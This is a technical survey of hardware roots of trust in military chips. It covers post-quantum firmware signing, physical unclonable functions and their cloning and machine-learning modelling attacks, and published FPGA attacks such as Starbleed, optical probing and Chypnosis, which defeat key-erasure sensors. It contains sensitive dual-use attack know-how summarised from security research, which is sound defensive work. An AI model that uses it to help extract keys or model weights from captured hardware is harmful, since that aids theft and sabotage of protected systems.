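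Each programme writes an anti-tamper plan, including a plan for managing keys where relevant, and independent evaluators check the result. The NSA helps confirm that the cryptography and the physical protection are equally strong, since a good cipher is useless if an enemy can read the key out of the chip. The directive lets programmes choose their techniques, such as tamper sensors that erase keys. It does not mention AI, and model weights get this protection only if a programme identifies them as critical program information.

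### Firmware signatures that a quantum computer can't forge

The quantum threat to today's signatures is hardest to fix in a chip's read-only boot code. The method for checking the maker's signature, and often the maker's public key or a hash of it, cannot change after manufacture. A weapon may stay in service for decades. An attacker who used a quantum computer to work out the maker's private key could sign malicious firmware that every chip with that root of trust would accept.

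The NSA has approved three replacements: ML-DSA-87 for signatures in general, and LMS and XMSS for signing software and firmware only (Stern 2026, an NSA conference talk). The NSA's guidance recommends LMS with 192-bit hashes.

LMS relies only on hash functions. The maker creates a large set of signing keys, each good for one signature, then hashes their public halves together in pairs until a single value remains. The chip needs only that value and a few identifying details to check any signature from the set. Ten rounds of pairing allow 2¹⁰ (1,024) signatures. The maker must never use the same key twice, because two signatures from one key can give an attacker enough information to forge a third.

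That suits a manufacturer that signs a few firmware releases a year under tight control, but not a chip that signs a new attestation whenever a server challenges it. For attestation, the approved choice is ML-DSA-87. Its signatures take up 4,627 bytes, compared with 96 bytes for P-384, which NVIDIA specified in 2025 but which is not on the NSA's new list.

According to Stern (2025), new purchases for national security systems should be capable of quantum resistance from 2027. All equipment on those systems should be capable of it by 2030, and the systems should actually be quantum-resistant by 2031. Encryption Consulting, a security vendor, lists quantum-resistant algorithms as mandatory for firmware signing by 2030.

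Stern also advises buyers to make sure that all new hardware can at least be upgraded to full quantum resistance, and adds that this probably requires a quantum-resistant signature at the root of trust. If only the later software were updated, an attacker who could forge the old signature could load malicious code before the new protections started. If the old signature check is fixed in a chip's read-only memory, fully solving the problem means replacing the chip.

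## Chip fingerprints: keys from manufacturing variation

A root of trust usually includes a secret key unique to the chip. A key stored in permanent memory stays there when the power is off, so an enemy who captures the chip can take it apart and search for the key. A physical unclonable function (PUF) instead lets the chip recompute the key at every start from tiny accidental differences between its transistors. Northrop Grumman's SHIELD dielet gets its identity this way.

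### The power-up pattern of memory cells

Commercial PUFs often use SRAM, the fast memory found in nearly every digital chip. An SRAM cell stores one bit in a loop of two inverters, circuits that turn a 1 into a 0 and a 0 into a 1. The loop has two stable states. When the power comes on, the cell holds no written bit yet, and the two inverters push it toward opposite states. Their transistors are never quite identical, so one push is stronger and the cell settles at 0 or 1.

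A given cell usually settles the same way each time, but the corresponding cell in the next chip off the production line may settle the other way. A few thousand cells therefore form a pattern particular to one chip. Manufacturers like SRAM because it needs no extra circuitry for this. Helfmeier, Boit and colleagues, in *Physical Vulnerabilities of Physically Unclonable Functions*, cite early SRAM-based products from NXP and Microsemi.

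A chip can derive its signing key from the pattern, and the maker can certify the matching public key. An SPDM challenge then works as before, and the verifier cannot tell whether the private key came from a PUF or from ordinary memory.

### Correcting the errors

Some cells are so evenly balanced that heat or electrical noise can make them settle at either 0 or 1. *A Robust SRAM-PUF Key Generation Scheme Based on Polar Codes* (2017) puts the error rate at 15–25% of cells, while practical applications require the key to fail no more than once in a billion attempts. One wrong bit makes a cryptographic key useless, so the chip has to correct every error.

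The standard method uses XOR, which compares two strings of bits and gives 0 where they agree and 1 where they differ.

1. At enrolment, the chip reads its fingerprint, w. It also picks a random key and encodes it as a longer string, the codeword c, which has enough redundancy to survive some errors.
2. It stores s = w XOR c in ordinary memory. Engineers call s the helper data and assume that an attacker can read it.
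3. At a later start, the chip takes a new reading, w′, which differs from w in a few places. It computes w′ XOR s, which equals c with errors in those same places.
4. A decoder removes the errors and recovers c, and therefore the key. The chip can also restore the original fingerprint, since w = c XOR s.

The simplest code repeats each key bit. If the key bit is 1 and the code repeats it five times, then c = 11111. If the chip's five cells read w = 10110, the chip stores s = w XOR c = 01001. Suppose the third cell flips at the next reading, giving w′ = 10010. The chip computes w′ XOR s = 11011 and takes the majority value, 1, which recovers the key bit.

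Suppose that each cell has a 10% chance of a wrong reading, independently of the others, and the key is 128 bits long. With five copies of each bit, the majority is wrong if at least three cells give wrong readings, which happens 0.86% of the time. The key is correct only if all 128 majorities are right, so the chance of losing it is 1 − (1 − 0.0086)¹²⁸, or about two in three.

| Copies of each bit | Cells needed | Chance that one key bit is wrong | Chance of losing the key |
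|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 128 | 10% | Almost certain |
| 5 | 640 | 0.86% | 67% |
| 15 | 1,920 | 0.0034% | 0.4% |
| 45 | 5,760 | About 5 in a trillion | About 6 in 10 billion |

Even with fifteen copies, about one start in 230 fails, which is far too many for a vehicle or a missile. If 15% of the cells err instead of 10%, the chip loses the key 7.5% of the time.

Designers therefore use stronger codes than plain repetition, or discard unreliable cells first. *SRAM-based Physically Unclonable Function using Lightweight Hamming-Code Fuzzy Extractor* (2025) describes a design that selects cells stable enough that its code needs to correct only one error. Either way, designers have to plan for the worst temperature the equipment will meet. *Comparative Analysis of SRAM PUF Temperature Susceptibility on Embedded Systems* (2026) shows that the wrong correction scheme can need more helper data than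 small embedded devices can spare. With a different scheme from the one above, tolerating four wrong bits took 30 KiB and tolerating eight took 1,600 KiB.

### What the stored helper data can leak

Anyone may read s, so it must not reveal the key. *Building Secure SRAM PUF Key Generators on Resource Constrained Devices* (2019) sets two conditions: the chip must recover the key despite a tolerable number of errors, and an attacker who has s must still be uncertain enough about the fingerprint.

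If cells are equally likely to settle at 0 or 1, a repetition code meets the second condition. Each group of bits in s shows which cells agree with one another, but the key bit could still be either value. But real cells may favor one value. *PUF for the Commons* (2023) reports SRAM in which 59.6% of cells settled at 1. With that bias, a group with mostly ones in s probably encodes a key bit of 0, since XOR with zeros leaves the fingerprint unchanged. If each key bit is copied fifteen times, an attacker who counts the ones in each group would guess the key bit correctly about 78% of the time.

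Using more copies makes the key more reliable but leaks more information to an attacker. *PUF for the Commons* combined repetition with a second code and measured both effects. In a configuration with 24 bytes of helper data, the attacker's remaining uncertainty fell from 182 bits with one copy to 82 bits with thirteen, which is too little for a 128-bit key. With fewer than five copies, however, the key failed too often. Using more cells solves the problem, but this is less practical in a very small tag than in a processor.

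### PUFs that answer many challenges

An SRAM PUF produces one response, which is supposed to stay inside the chip. Other PUFs accept many challenges from outside and return a response to each. *Modeling Attacks on Physical Unclonable Functions* (Rührmair, Sehnke et al., 2010) calls the first kind "weak" and the second "strong". The names don't refer to quality, as the same group pointed out in a later paper, and attackers have done far more damage to strong PUFs.

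The classic strong PUF is the arbiter PUF. Two electrical signals race along parallel paths through, say, 64 stages. Each bit of the challenge sets whether the paths cross at one stage, and a circuit at the end outputs 0 or 1 depending on which signal arrives first. There are 2⁶⁴ possible challenges, so recording every answer at a million a second would take more than 580,000 years. The owner records a few thousand challenges and answers before deploying the chip and later checks the chip against that list. The chip needs no cipher, which makes the design attractive for cheap devices.

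An attacker doesn't need the full list, because the answers follow a simple rule:

response = sign(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₆₄x₆₄)

Each w is a fixed delay difference at one stage, not one of the fingerprint bits above. Each x is +1 or −1 and is determined by the challenge. Only the 64 delay differences are secret. Every observed answer narrows their possible values, and logistic regression, a simple machine-learning method, can estimate them.

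Using a PC worth less than €1,000, Rührmair and colleagues needed 2,555 challenge-response pairs and 0.13 seconds of training to predict a simulated 64-stage PUF's responses with 99% accuracy, and 640 pairs for 95% accuracy. A real arbiter PUF changes about 5% of its own answers when the temperature shifts by 45 °C, so a verifier that tolerates those errors would also accept an attacker's software that is 95% accurate. In a follow-up paper, *PUF Modeling Attacks on Simulated and Silicon Data* (2013), Rührmair, Sölter and colleagues used more than four million pairs from real chips and found nearly the same accuracy.

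Designers responded by running several arbiter PUFs side by side and combining their answers with XOR. In 2010, learning a combination of six took 200,000 pairs and 31 hours of training. *Lightweight Strategy for XOR PUFs as Security Primitives for Resource-constrained IoT device* (2022) reports that a neural network learned a combination of nine in ten minutes with 99% accuracy, though it needed 40 million pairs. The same method failed on eight PUFs of 128 stages each after 48 hours and 80 million pairs. Designers can't keep adding PUFs indefinitely, because each one makes the genuine chip's answers less stable.

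An attacker who chooses the challenges can succeed with far fewer pairs. *Breaking XOR Arbiter PUFs with Chosen Challenge Attack* (2023) describes an attack on nine combined PUFs in a real FPGA, using 75,000 training pairs. Collecting the pairs took about 57 hours, and modelling them took two to three minutes. The model predicted each of the nine component PUFs with more than 96% accuracy. If the errors are independent, combining nine predictions at about that accuracy would give the correct output only about 75% of the time. Accuracy figures are hard to compare without the number of training pairs, so *Cross-Layer Roots of Trust* (2026) calls for reporting both.

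Newer PUF designs have also been broken. *Unified Framework for Qualifying Security Boundary of PUFs Against Machine Learning Attacks* (Fei, Hu and colleagues, 2026) lists one design from 2018 that was broken in 2020 and another from 2020 that was broken in 2024. Both had survived only the attacks known at the time. Instead of testing a design against known attacks, Fei and colleagues simulate a million or more random PUFs, keep those that match the answers an attacker has seen, and measure how far they agree on a new challenge. In a toy PUF with three stages, an attacker who knows three answers can predict a fourth about 70% of the time. The method does not depend on a particular learning algorithm, but it needs a correct mathematical model of the PUF.

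Hashing the answer before it leaves the chip blocks this kind of modelling, unless the attacker can probe the signals inside. But hashing requires the chip to correct errors internally, which removes much of the simplicity that made strong PUFs attractive. SRAM PUFs avoid this modelling because each cell is nearly independent of its neighbours and the answer stays on the chip. They are the more credible choice for protecting military keys, provided that nobody can read the cells directly.

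### Copying an SRAM fingerprint

PUFs are not always unclonable. Helfmeier, Boit and colleagues made a physical copy of an SRAM PUF at the Technical University of Berlin, as they reported in *Cloning Physically Unclonable Functions* (2013). Laboratory instruments can reveal how each cell settles, for example by detecting the faint light that switching transistors emit. The group then used a focused ion beam, a tool for editing finished circuits, to alter the transistors of a second chip so that its cells settled in the same pattern and gave an identical response. The target was the group's own proof of concept, not a commercial security chip.

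The original chip does not detect such an inspection. In their survey of physical attacks, Helfmeier and colleagues report that a laboratory can remove as much as 99% of a chip's thickness without changing its SRAM fingerprint. They attribute this to conflicting requirements, because a fingerprint that is robust enough to survive heat and age, as manufacturers want, also survives an attacker's preparations. A coating PUF resists this kind of attack better because its fingerprint comes from a layer over the chip, and damage to that layer changes the key.

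*On the Effectiveness of the Remanence Decay Side-Channel to Clone Memory-based PUFs*, by Oren, Sadeghi and Wachsmann, describes a cheaper attack that works without opening the chip's package. It relies on SRAM briefly keeping its data after losing power. In the two 65-nanometre test chips, old data faded over about two thousandths of a second. A shorter interruption leaves a mixture of old data and fingerprint, and an attacker can work out the fingerprint bit by bit from the chip's behaviour after many such interruptions. The attack used ordinary electronics laboratory equipment, including a pulse generator. It works only if the chip overwrites the PUF's memory with known data after reading it, as designs that share the memory with other functions usually do. It is also practical only for small fingerprints, because up to 5% of the cells changed between one interruption and the next and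 the attacker has to search for the changes.

An attacker may not need the fingerprint. Helfmeier and colleagues note that probes inside the chip can pick up data after the processor has decrypted it, and that data could include model weights. A PUF protects a key while the chip is off but offers much less protection to data on a running chip.

### A key circuit that destroys itself

Eric Hunt-Schroeder, an engineer at the chipmaker Marvell and a doctoral student at the University of Vermont, began work on a self-destructing PUF after reading reports of cloned SRAM fingerprints. *Self-Destructing Circuits and More Security Schemes* (Moore, 2024) reports that the team presented it at a circuits conference in February 2024. *Researchers reveal chips that commit 'circuit suicide'* (Harper) reports that the demonstration used a 3-nanometre test chip. The work became part of Hunt-Schroeder's 2025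 dissertation.

The chip raises the voltage on the lines to the circuits that generate the key. The higher current pushes metal atoms out of the narrowest wires until the wires break. Transistors built for less than 1 volt receive 2.5 volts, which punctures their insulation and short-circuits them. *Enhancing Chip Security With Physical Unclonable Functions And Self-Destruction* (Hunt-Schroeder, 2025) describes the corruption of the key as irreversible. If the chip stores its model weights encrypted under that key alone, the weights become unreadable too.

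Tian Xia, who led the Vermont work, suggests military uses in which data should exist only "until the mission is complete", according to VTTA, a Vermont technology association. Owners could also destroy the key circuit before scrapping equipment, which would stop the resale of old parts that SHIELD was meant to detect.

The scheme needs electricity and a trigger. A chip with no power cannot raise its own voltage, so an enemy who recovers dead equipment has time to work on it before switching it on. A sensor in the case could trigger the destruction if the system has a backup battery, but then a false alarm would permanently disable a working weapon.

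### MIT's paired chips

PUF designers worry about theft of the expected responses as well as inspection under a microscope. If a verifier checks each PUF's response against a stored copy, a thief who steals the copies can imitate every chip, as with SHIELD's key server. In February 2026, MIT engineers presented a way to avoid storing copies. *Self-Programmable Twin PUFs Via Photovoltaic Energy Harvesting During The Pre-Wafer-Dicing Stage* (Lee, Jung and colleagues, 2026) describes two chips that share one fingerprint, so each can authenticate the other.

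The MIT team gave neighbouring dies a common fingerprint while they were still joined on the wafer:

1. The designers place a pair of transistors on each side of the line where the saw will pass, and join the four with metal wires.
2. An LED shines on the wafer. Light-sensitive circuits on the chips turn the light into electricity and put a high voltage on the transistors.
3. The insulation in one transistor breaks down first. Random variation decides which, so nobody can predict it. The wiring then forces the opposite result on the neighbouring die.
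4. The saw cuts the wires. Each die keeps a permanent record of the same random event, one as the mirror image of the other.

MIT News' *Chip-processing method could assist cryptography schemes to keep data secure* compares the result to a torn sheet of paper, whose two ragged edges fit only each other. Tidwell (2026), in *MIT Pioneers Two-Chip Authentication to Secure Cryptographic Schemes*, reports measurements from prototypes made on a 65-nanometre process, with 1,024 cells per chip. Paired fingerprints matched in 98.4% of cells on average, and those of unrelated chips matched in about half. Repeated readings of one chip had an error rate of 0.4%, far below the usual rate for SRAM.

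A 98.4% match still leaves about 16 mismatched cells in 1,024. If the two chips used 128 cells directly as a key, their keys would agree only about one time in eight. The chips have enough cells to fix this with error correction. With seven cells per key bit, or 896 in total, mismatches at that rate would spoil the key in about 0.03% of pairs. The chips would have to store or exchange helper data, so the project's lead author's claim that there is "no need to store any information" may be true only of secrets.

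The paired chips need no server, so there is no central database to steal, and they can check each other on a ship or in a vehicle with no radio link. Signatures offer the same advantages, since a verifier needs only a public key and a trusted root certificate. The paired chips are therefore most useful where signatures take too much power or circuitry. MIT's example is a swallowed medical sensor and the patch that receives its signal. A small battlefield sensor and its receiver would be a similar case. Lockheed Martin helped fund the research, but the team has not announced a military application.

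Pairing chips this way is inflexible. If one chip fails, its partner cannot authenticate any other chip, and a depot cannot fit a spare. A headquarters would need a thousand partner chips to check a thousand sensors. The owner also cannot cancel a lost device in a central record, and has to reach the surviving partner chip instead.

Capture is the more serious problem, because anyone who reads one chip's fingerprint also has the other's. In *Unveiling the Vulnerability of Oxide-Breakdown-Based PUF*, Saraza-Canflanca, Fodor and colleagues showed that a microscope can distinguish broken from unbroken insulation in a related design, although engineers once thought the two looked alike. They removed the metal layers from a 28-nanometre chip and scanned the transistors with an electron microscope. Transistors with broken insulation looked darker, and software read 1,503 of 1,504 cells correctly.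 When the software set aside seven doubtful cells, it read all the others correctly, which left only 2⁷, or 128, possible keys to try. The attack needs visible electrical contacts at the transistors, and nobody has published a test of it on MIT's chips. But those chips rely on the same physical effect, so their designers need to show that they resist the attack.

### Air Force keys on demand

The Air Force Research Laboratory still uses a server but has tried to make better use of it. *Physical Unclonable Function (PUF) safeguards security of sensitive data*, from the Air Force's technology transfer office (DAFT3), describes patent 12,395,357, by the laboratory's Donald Telesca and Bertrand Cambou of Northern Arizona University. The device encrypts a file with a key from its PUF and does not keep the key. To open the file, it needs a random number that selects which part of the PUF to read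 and a second message, the "ID Access", that specifies how to read it, including the electrical conditions. Telesca likens the two to a username and password and recommends sending them separately.

The PUF cells have three states instead of two. In ternary designs, the third state typically marks cells that settle unpredictably, so the device can leave them out of the key. *A Proof of Concept SRAM-based Physically Unclonable Function (PUF) Key Generation Mechanism* (2019) explores this idea for SRAM. It also examines the tradeoff in using strong error correction, which recovers the key without errors but risks accepting the wrong chip.

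One use DAFT3 suggests is a pilot's manual that opens one section at a time as the mission requires, so that an enemy who captures the aircraft does not get the whole manual. The same arrangement could keep an AI model locked until a commander releases it, but it would not protect the model after decryption. The server also needs an image of each PUF to know which key a device will produce. DAFT3 discusses the military applications as possibilities. Cambou co-founded a company, High Entropy Security, to commercialise the work.

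### Fingerprinting the links between chiplets

A fingerprint can also come from the wiring between chips. The NSA's level 1 guide largely leaves out packages that combine several chiplets. MITRE's *Delay-based Physical Unclonable Functions for Chiplet Interconnects* (2026), a patent granted on 23 June, addresses part of this gap. One chiplet prompts another to send a signal through the interposer, the layer of wiring beneath them. The first chiplet measures the signal's characteristics, which depend on small variations in the wires, and stores the result as a baseline. At later checks, it repeats the measurement and compares the result with the baseline.

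If someone replaces a chiplet or taps a wire to copy model weights on their way from memory, the signal's timing may change. Heat and age also affect timing, so comparing it with the baseline requires a tolerance, and a careful attacker would try to stay within it. If the firm that assembled the package added the tap before the first measurement, the altered timing becomes the baseline, and later checks will match it.

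## Programmable chips in weapons and the attacks on them

A secret key protects a chip only if nobody can observe the chip using it. Many radars, radios and drones rely on field-programmable gate arrays (FPGAs), which use a key to decrypt their circuit design each time they start. Since 2012, researchers have repeatedly found ways to read that design, and sometimes the key.

### Why weapons use FPGAs

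A field-programmable gate array (FPGA) leaves the factory as a grid of small logic cells, memory blocks and switchable wires. A file called a bitstream sets what each cell computes and how the wires connect. A radar receiver has to process a continuous stream of radio samples with a short, predictable delay. An FPGA can do this by giving each processing step its own circuit and running all the circuits at once. A custom chip could do the same on less power, but it is expensive to design one for the small numbers in which armed forces buy most weapons, and nobody can rewire it when the enemy changes its jamming.

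AMD became a leading FPGA maker when it bought Xilinx in 2022. Its slides for a space electronics workshop list radar imaging, communications, surveillance and anti-tamper among the military uses of FPGAs (AMD, 2025). Newer devices can also run AI models. The Versal RF chips that AMD (2024) announced combine radio-signal converters, signal processing, AI engines and programmable logic, so a drone could classify a radar signal without sending it to a server.

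An enemy who captures such a chip may want its bitstream, which shows how the equipment works, including how a radar filters out jamming. The enemy may also want any model weights it holds. In *Is Backside the New Backdoor in Modern SoCs?*, Vashistha, Rahman and colleagues count model weights among the secrets a modern chip has to protect.

### How an FPGA checks its own design

Most FPGAs store their configuration in SRAM, which loses its contents without power. As Lohrke and Tajik explain, these chips must reload the bitstream from a separate memory chip at every start, and anyone holding the circuit board can copy the file on its way in. The maker of the equipment therefore encrypts it. Hackaday's *Researchers Break FPGA Encryption Using FPGA Encryption* (2020) describes the protection in Xilinx's 7-Series, a 28-nanometre family. It works roughly like this:

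1. Before deployment, the equipment maker writes an AES key into the FPGA, either in permanent fuses or in a small memory that a battery keeps alive.
2. At power-on, the FPGA reads the encrypted bitstream and decrypts it block by block.
3. It computes a keyed hash, called an HMAC, over the data and compares the result with a tag in the file. Only someone with the HMAC key can make a valid tag.
4. If the two match, the new circuit starts.

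This is a form of secure boot, except that the same secret is used to create and check the tag. The FPGA needs another circuit to send an attestation to a verifier, and that circuit may be part of the bitstream. If it is, an attacker who can forge bitstreams can also change the chip's attestations.

Newer chip families start from fixed boot code and can check public-key signatures. AMD lists LMS, the hash-based scheme that the NSA recommends for firmware, among the validated algorithms in the boot code of its second-generation Versal chips.

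A weapon has to start without anyone typing a password, so captured equipment usually contains everything needed to decrypt its own bitstream. *SoK* (2026), a survey of two decades of hardware reverse engineering, finds that attackers can often defeat bitstream encryption by measuring the chip's power use or radio emissions, observing it optically, or exploiting bugs in the protection.

### An undocumented key in the ProASIC3

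The ProASIC3, designed by Actel and later sold by Microsemi, needs no external configuration file because it stores its configuration in flash memory on the chip. *Breakthrough silicon scanning discovers backdoor in military chip* (Skorobogatov and Woods, 2012) reported undocumented functions in one model, the A3P250. The functions were built into the silicon rather than loaded as firmware, and a secret key unlocked them through JTAG, a port that engineers use to test and program chips.

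According to a draft reproduced in *Backdoor Found (Maybe) in Chinese-Made Military Silicon Chips* (Schneier, 2012), someone with the key could disable or reprogram a chip even if its owner had locked it. The researchers found the key by measuring the chip's emissions with their own sensitive technique. The conference slides for *Breakthrough silicon scanning discovers backdoor in military chip* estimate that ordinary power-analysis equipment would have needed hundreds of years to extract a key protected this way. The researchers said their equipment took one day and that the same key worked across several chip families.

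Microsemi rejected the word "backdoor". In eeNews Europe's *Microsemi tackles FPGA security worries*, the company said that it disables the internal test facility in every chip it ships and that only the customer's passcode can open it. It also said there was "no designed feature" for getting around the user's security. SecurityWeek reported a suspicion that the researchers had bought a used chip and recovered its previous owner's passcode. That explanation fits poorly with the researchers' report that one key opened chips from different families.

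Errata Security (2012) thought both sides could be right, because the chip may have several levels of access, with a default key for the higher level that customers did not know about. The blog also noted that Microsemi's statement did not address the researchers' finding that they had read back the chip's configuration, which the maker had said was impossible in any mode.

The dispute is partly about intent. The researchers acknowledge in their slides that chipmakers add undocumented functions for testing and debugging, and an engineer may have left this one in for that reason. The motive makes little difference to a weapon's owner, because an enemy who extracts a shared key from one captured chip can use it on every chip that accepts it, and nobody can patch the silicon.

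There is also no evidence that a Chinese factory added the functions. That story spread after an early draft leaked in May 2012, according to Skorobogatov's *Latest news on my Hardware Security Research*. The paper attributes the functions to the American companies Actel and Microsemi.

### Looking through the back of a chip

Silicon is opaque to visible light but transparent to much of the near-infrared. It absorbs light strongly only when the photons carry more than about 1.1 electronvolts. Photons with a wavelength of 1.3 micrometres carry about 0.95, so most pass through. Layers of metal wiring block the view of the transistors from the front of a chip, but the back is bare silicon, so this light can reach them from there.

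Many modern chips are mounted upside down in their packages. This flip-chip arrangement shortens the connections and helps with cooling, but it also leaves the back of the chip facing outwards, often covered only by a metal lid. Vashistha and colleagues describe several ways to observe the transistors from the back. Transistors glow faintly when they switch. The voltage on a transistor also slightly changes how it reflects a laser beam, so a detector can follow signals without touching the circuit. A laser can also warm individual memory cells, which changes the chip's supply current differently for a 0 and a 1.

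The semiconductor industry developed the microscopes used for this work to find faults in its own products. They are expensive to buy, but Vashistha and colleagues note that laboratories rent them out for a few hundred dollars an hour.

Tajik, Lohrke and colleagues (2017), in *On the Power of Optical Contactless Probing*, used an optical probe to attack the bitstream decryption of a commercial 28-nanometre FPGA. They recovered the decrypted data without the key by watching the decryption circuit through the back of the chip, which needed no polishing or other preparation. Their microscope could resolve only about one micrometre, far coarser than the chip's smallest features, but this was enough because a circuit that holds or carries a bit is much larger than those features.

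The team estimated that the optical analysis and the reverse engineering of the security circuits would take less than ten working days. Renting the microscope for ten eight-hour days at $300 an hour would cost $24,000, a small sum for a state that has captured a radar.

The following year, some of the same researchers extracted the key itself. In *Key Extraction Using Thermal Laser Stimulation*, Lohrke, Tajik and colleagues used a heating laser to read the AES key from the battery-backed memory of a Xilinx UltraScale FPGA. The FPGA was switched off, so none of its sensors was working. They had told Xilinx in December 2017. They warn that Intel and Microsemi FPGAs, and any chip that uses SRAM, are vulnerable in principle. That includes chips that derive their key from an SRAM fingerprint, and Helfmeier and colleagues had already cloned such a fingerprint.

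### Starbleed

Starbleed, an attack presented in 2020 in *The Unpatchable Silicon* by Ender, Moradi and Paar, broke the bitstream protection of the whole 7-Series and the older Virtex-6 without a microscope. The attacker needs only access to the port through which the FPGA loads its bitstream, and on some systems might reach that port over a network.

The flaw comes from combining two design decisions. The first is the encryption mode, cipher block chaining, in which the FPGA recovers each block of plain data by decrypting it and XORing the result with the previous encrypted block:

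P₂ = Dec(K, C₂) XOR C₁

Flipping one bit of C₁ flips the same bit of P₂. An attacker who knows or can guess P₂ can therefore change it to a different value without knowing K. Cryptographers have long known about this weakness, and the HMAC tag should reveal any such change.

The second decision was to have the FPGA interpret the commands in the encrypted header before verifying them (The Hacker News, 2020). A changed command can therefore make the chip decrypt pieces of its own bitstream and expose them to the attacker. The tag check fails only after the data have leaked.

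Authenticity also fails, because the HMAC key is inside the encrypted bitstream and an attacker who can read the bitstream has the key too. According to The Hacker News, the attacker can then make the FPGA encrypt a bitstream of their choice and produce a valid tag for it. A genuine 7-Series chip would load this forged design as if its owner had approved it.

Xilinx could not send customers an update, because any substantial change to the protocol requires new hardware, as Ender and colleagues concluded. Owners can restrict access to the configuration port or replace the chip, but for a captured radar, only replacing the chip before the capture would have helped.

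### Chypnosis: freezing a chip before it can erase its keys

Reading a stored bit with a laser takes far longer than one cycle of a chip's clock, so the attacker usually has to stop the clock first. Designers of secure chips therefore add sensors that detect a stopped clock or a falling voltage and trigger a circuit that overwrites the keys.

*Chypnosis* (Mitard, Monfared and colleagues, 2025) describes a way around these sensors. The attack very quickly lowers the supply voltage to a little over half its normal level. The transistors are then too weak to switch, so the clock stops, but the memory cells keep their contents. The clock sensors in the experiment detected the stop, but the overwriting circuit couldn't run because its transistors couldn't switch either.

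The chip's built-in voltage sensor failed for another reason. It samples the voltage repeatedly, and the drop ended before it could process a low sample. A drop five times as long set off the alarm.

The team tested two 28-nanometre Xilinx chips. After taking 20,000 training measurements with known data, it recovered the first byte of an AES key on an Artix-7 by sending radio waves into the power supply wires and measuring the reflections with a laboratory network analyser. Masking protected the key by splitting each bit into random shares, so that no single share reveals anything. This defence works well against attackers who average many measurements of a running chip, but a frozen chip holds all its shares constant at the same time.

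The team used a failure-analysis microscope to tell a stored 1 from a stored 0 on a Kintex-7 chip. Scanning each register took about 35 minutes. A 128-bit key in three shares occupies 384 registers, so scanning them one by one would take a little over nine days. At $300 an hour, that would cost about $67,000, or less if several registers fit into one scan. The team did not extract a whole key with the microscope in the experiment.

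The researchers reported the attack to AMD and to Microchip, which now owns Microsemi. Ruhr University Bochum's *Researchers Uncover New Security Vulnerability in FPGA Chips* (2025) reports that they also bypassed the alert handler of OpenTitan, an open-source root of trust, after loading it onto an FPGA.

AMD's *Undervoltage-based Static Side-channel Attacks (“Chypnosis”) on FPGAs*, first published in September 2025, acknowledges that the Artix-7 and Kintex-7 are affected. It lists twelve other product lines, including Versal, as under investigation. AMD advises concerned customers to add a clock monitor with an asynchronous reset, which clears the registers without waiting for a clock tick. The researchers had tested this fix, and AMD believed it could work but had not confirmed it.

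The fix held for about a year, until Dana, Butler and colleagues built that sensor into OpenTitan and defeated it with extreme cold (*Chypothermia*, September 2026). Clock generators and sensors contain analog circuits, which depend on precise voltages and currents. At −196 °C, the temperature of liquid nitrogen, these circuits fail while the digital memory keeps its data, so the clock stops without setting off an alarm. The team tested the effect on two AMD chips and a Microchip PolarFire.

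A temperature alarm is not enough protection, as Dana and colleagues explain using the example of a military drone. A drone may fly at high altitude or over the Arctic, so an alarm set too close to normal temperatures could erase its keys mid-mission. They put the practical limit for the alarm at about −40 °C. Their second attack stays above that temperature. Moderate cold slows the clock sensor, and a rapid voltage drop then halts the chip before the sensor responds. A household-style freeze spray can provide the cooling, though with less control than a laboratory chamber.

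They also propose a defence, a sensor that heats itself to stay at its normal working temperature. It withstood their attack, but the asynchronous reset had also passed its designers' tests.

### The optical attacks of 2026

AMD published two bulletins in 2026 about optical attacks on the 7-Series. Both attacks read configuration data after the chip has decrypted it.

The first attack exploits a safety feature that lets an FPGA reread its configuration in the background and check it for errors, since radiation occasionally flips a bit, which could change the circuit. During this check, the configuration data cross an internal bus unencrypted. AMD's *Optical Probing of Readback CRC Bus* (10 February 2026) credits one academic team with the finding. *Leakback CRC* (Seifert, Paar and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack by another team that recovered enough data to reconstruct the complete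 circuit.

The attack cannot retrieve data that change while the chip runs, because the error check does not cover them. This attack would therefore expose a neural network wired directly into the logic, along with any weights fixed there, but not weights that the chip loads into working memory.

AMD disclosed the second attack on 2 September. A designer who no longer trusts the 7-Series decryption engine after Starbleed can build a separate cipher in the programmable logic. That circuit decrypts part of a bitstream and passes it to an internal configuration port, which reconfigures one region of the FPGA while the rest keeps running. AMD's *Optical Side-Channel Probing of the Internal Configuration Access Port* (2026) reports that Antonio Saavedra, who also worked on Leakback CRC, optically recovered the decrypted data as it crossed this port on an Artix-7 XC7A200T. AMD believes other 7-Series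 chips and the related Zynq-7000 are exposed in principle.

Replacing the cipher therefore fixes Starbleed but not the optical problem, because any FPGA has to hold its design unencrypted to run it. Large FPGAs built from several dies have a similar weakness. AMD's *Design Advisory for 7 Series, UltraScale/UltraScale+ Stacked Silicon Interconnect (SSIT) Devices* (July 2025) warns that someone who takes the package apart can read the unencrypted configuration from the connections between dies, which AMD had treated as internal. AMD offers a mitigation for this weakness.

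### Shields, erasure and sealed boxes

Secure chips often carry a mesh of fine wires over their circuits, and cutting a wire triggers an alarm. The mesh is normally only on the front, but in *iPROBE V2*, Gao, Wang and colleagues designed one for both sides to stop attackers who cut holes with a focused ion beam and touch the circuit's wires with a probe. In a computer layout of an AES circuit, the design reduced the area open to such probing by nearly 80%, while adding less than 2% to area and delay and about 7% to power. About a fifth of the originally exposed area remains open to probing. The design also detects only complete cuts, so it would not detect a laser beam, which cuts no wires.

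Like the self-destructing PUF, key erasure needs power and can be set off by a false alarm. It also needs a working sensor and enough time to finish. The attacks on UltraScale, the 7-Series and OpenTitan each took away the power, the sensor or the time. Mitard and colleagues note that some systems must keep operating after an alarm. Erasing keys can also leak information through power consumption, so careful designs overwrite them with random values instead of zeros.

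A sealed enclosure works earlier, by keeping the attacker away from the chip. AMD recommends enclosures that show or respond to tampering, and hard coatings that make the back of the die difficult to reach. Mitard and colleagues suggest burying the power supply wires inside the circuit board, so that an attacker would have to drill to reach them and might destroy the board. These measures can also be added to boards that use existing chips, but they add weight and cost.

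On 12 November 2026 AMD announced a chip with some of this protection built in. *AMD launches tamper-resistant Versal chips for security* (Sugue, 2026) describes a second die full of sensors, bonded to the back of the main one and covering it completely. If someone removes the protection die or tampers with it, the chip does not start. AMD calls the Versal TR line the first FPGA-based devices with built-in protection against attacks through the back of the chip. The chips can perform up to 369 trillion 8-bit operations a second, enough to run substantial AI models on a vehicle or drone. AMD lists defence as one of the markets for them.

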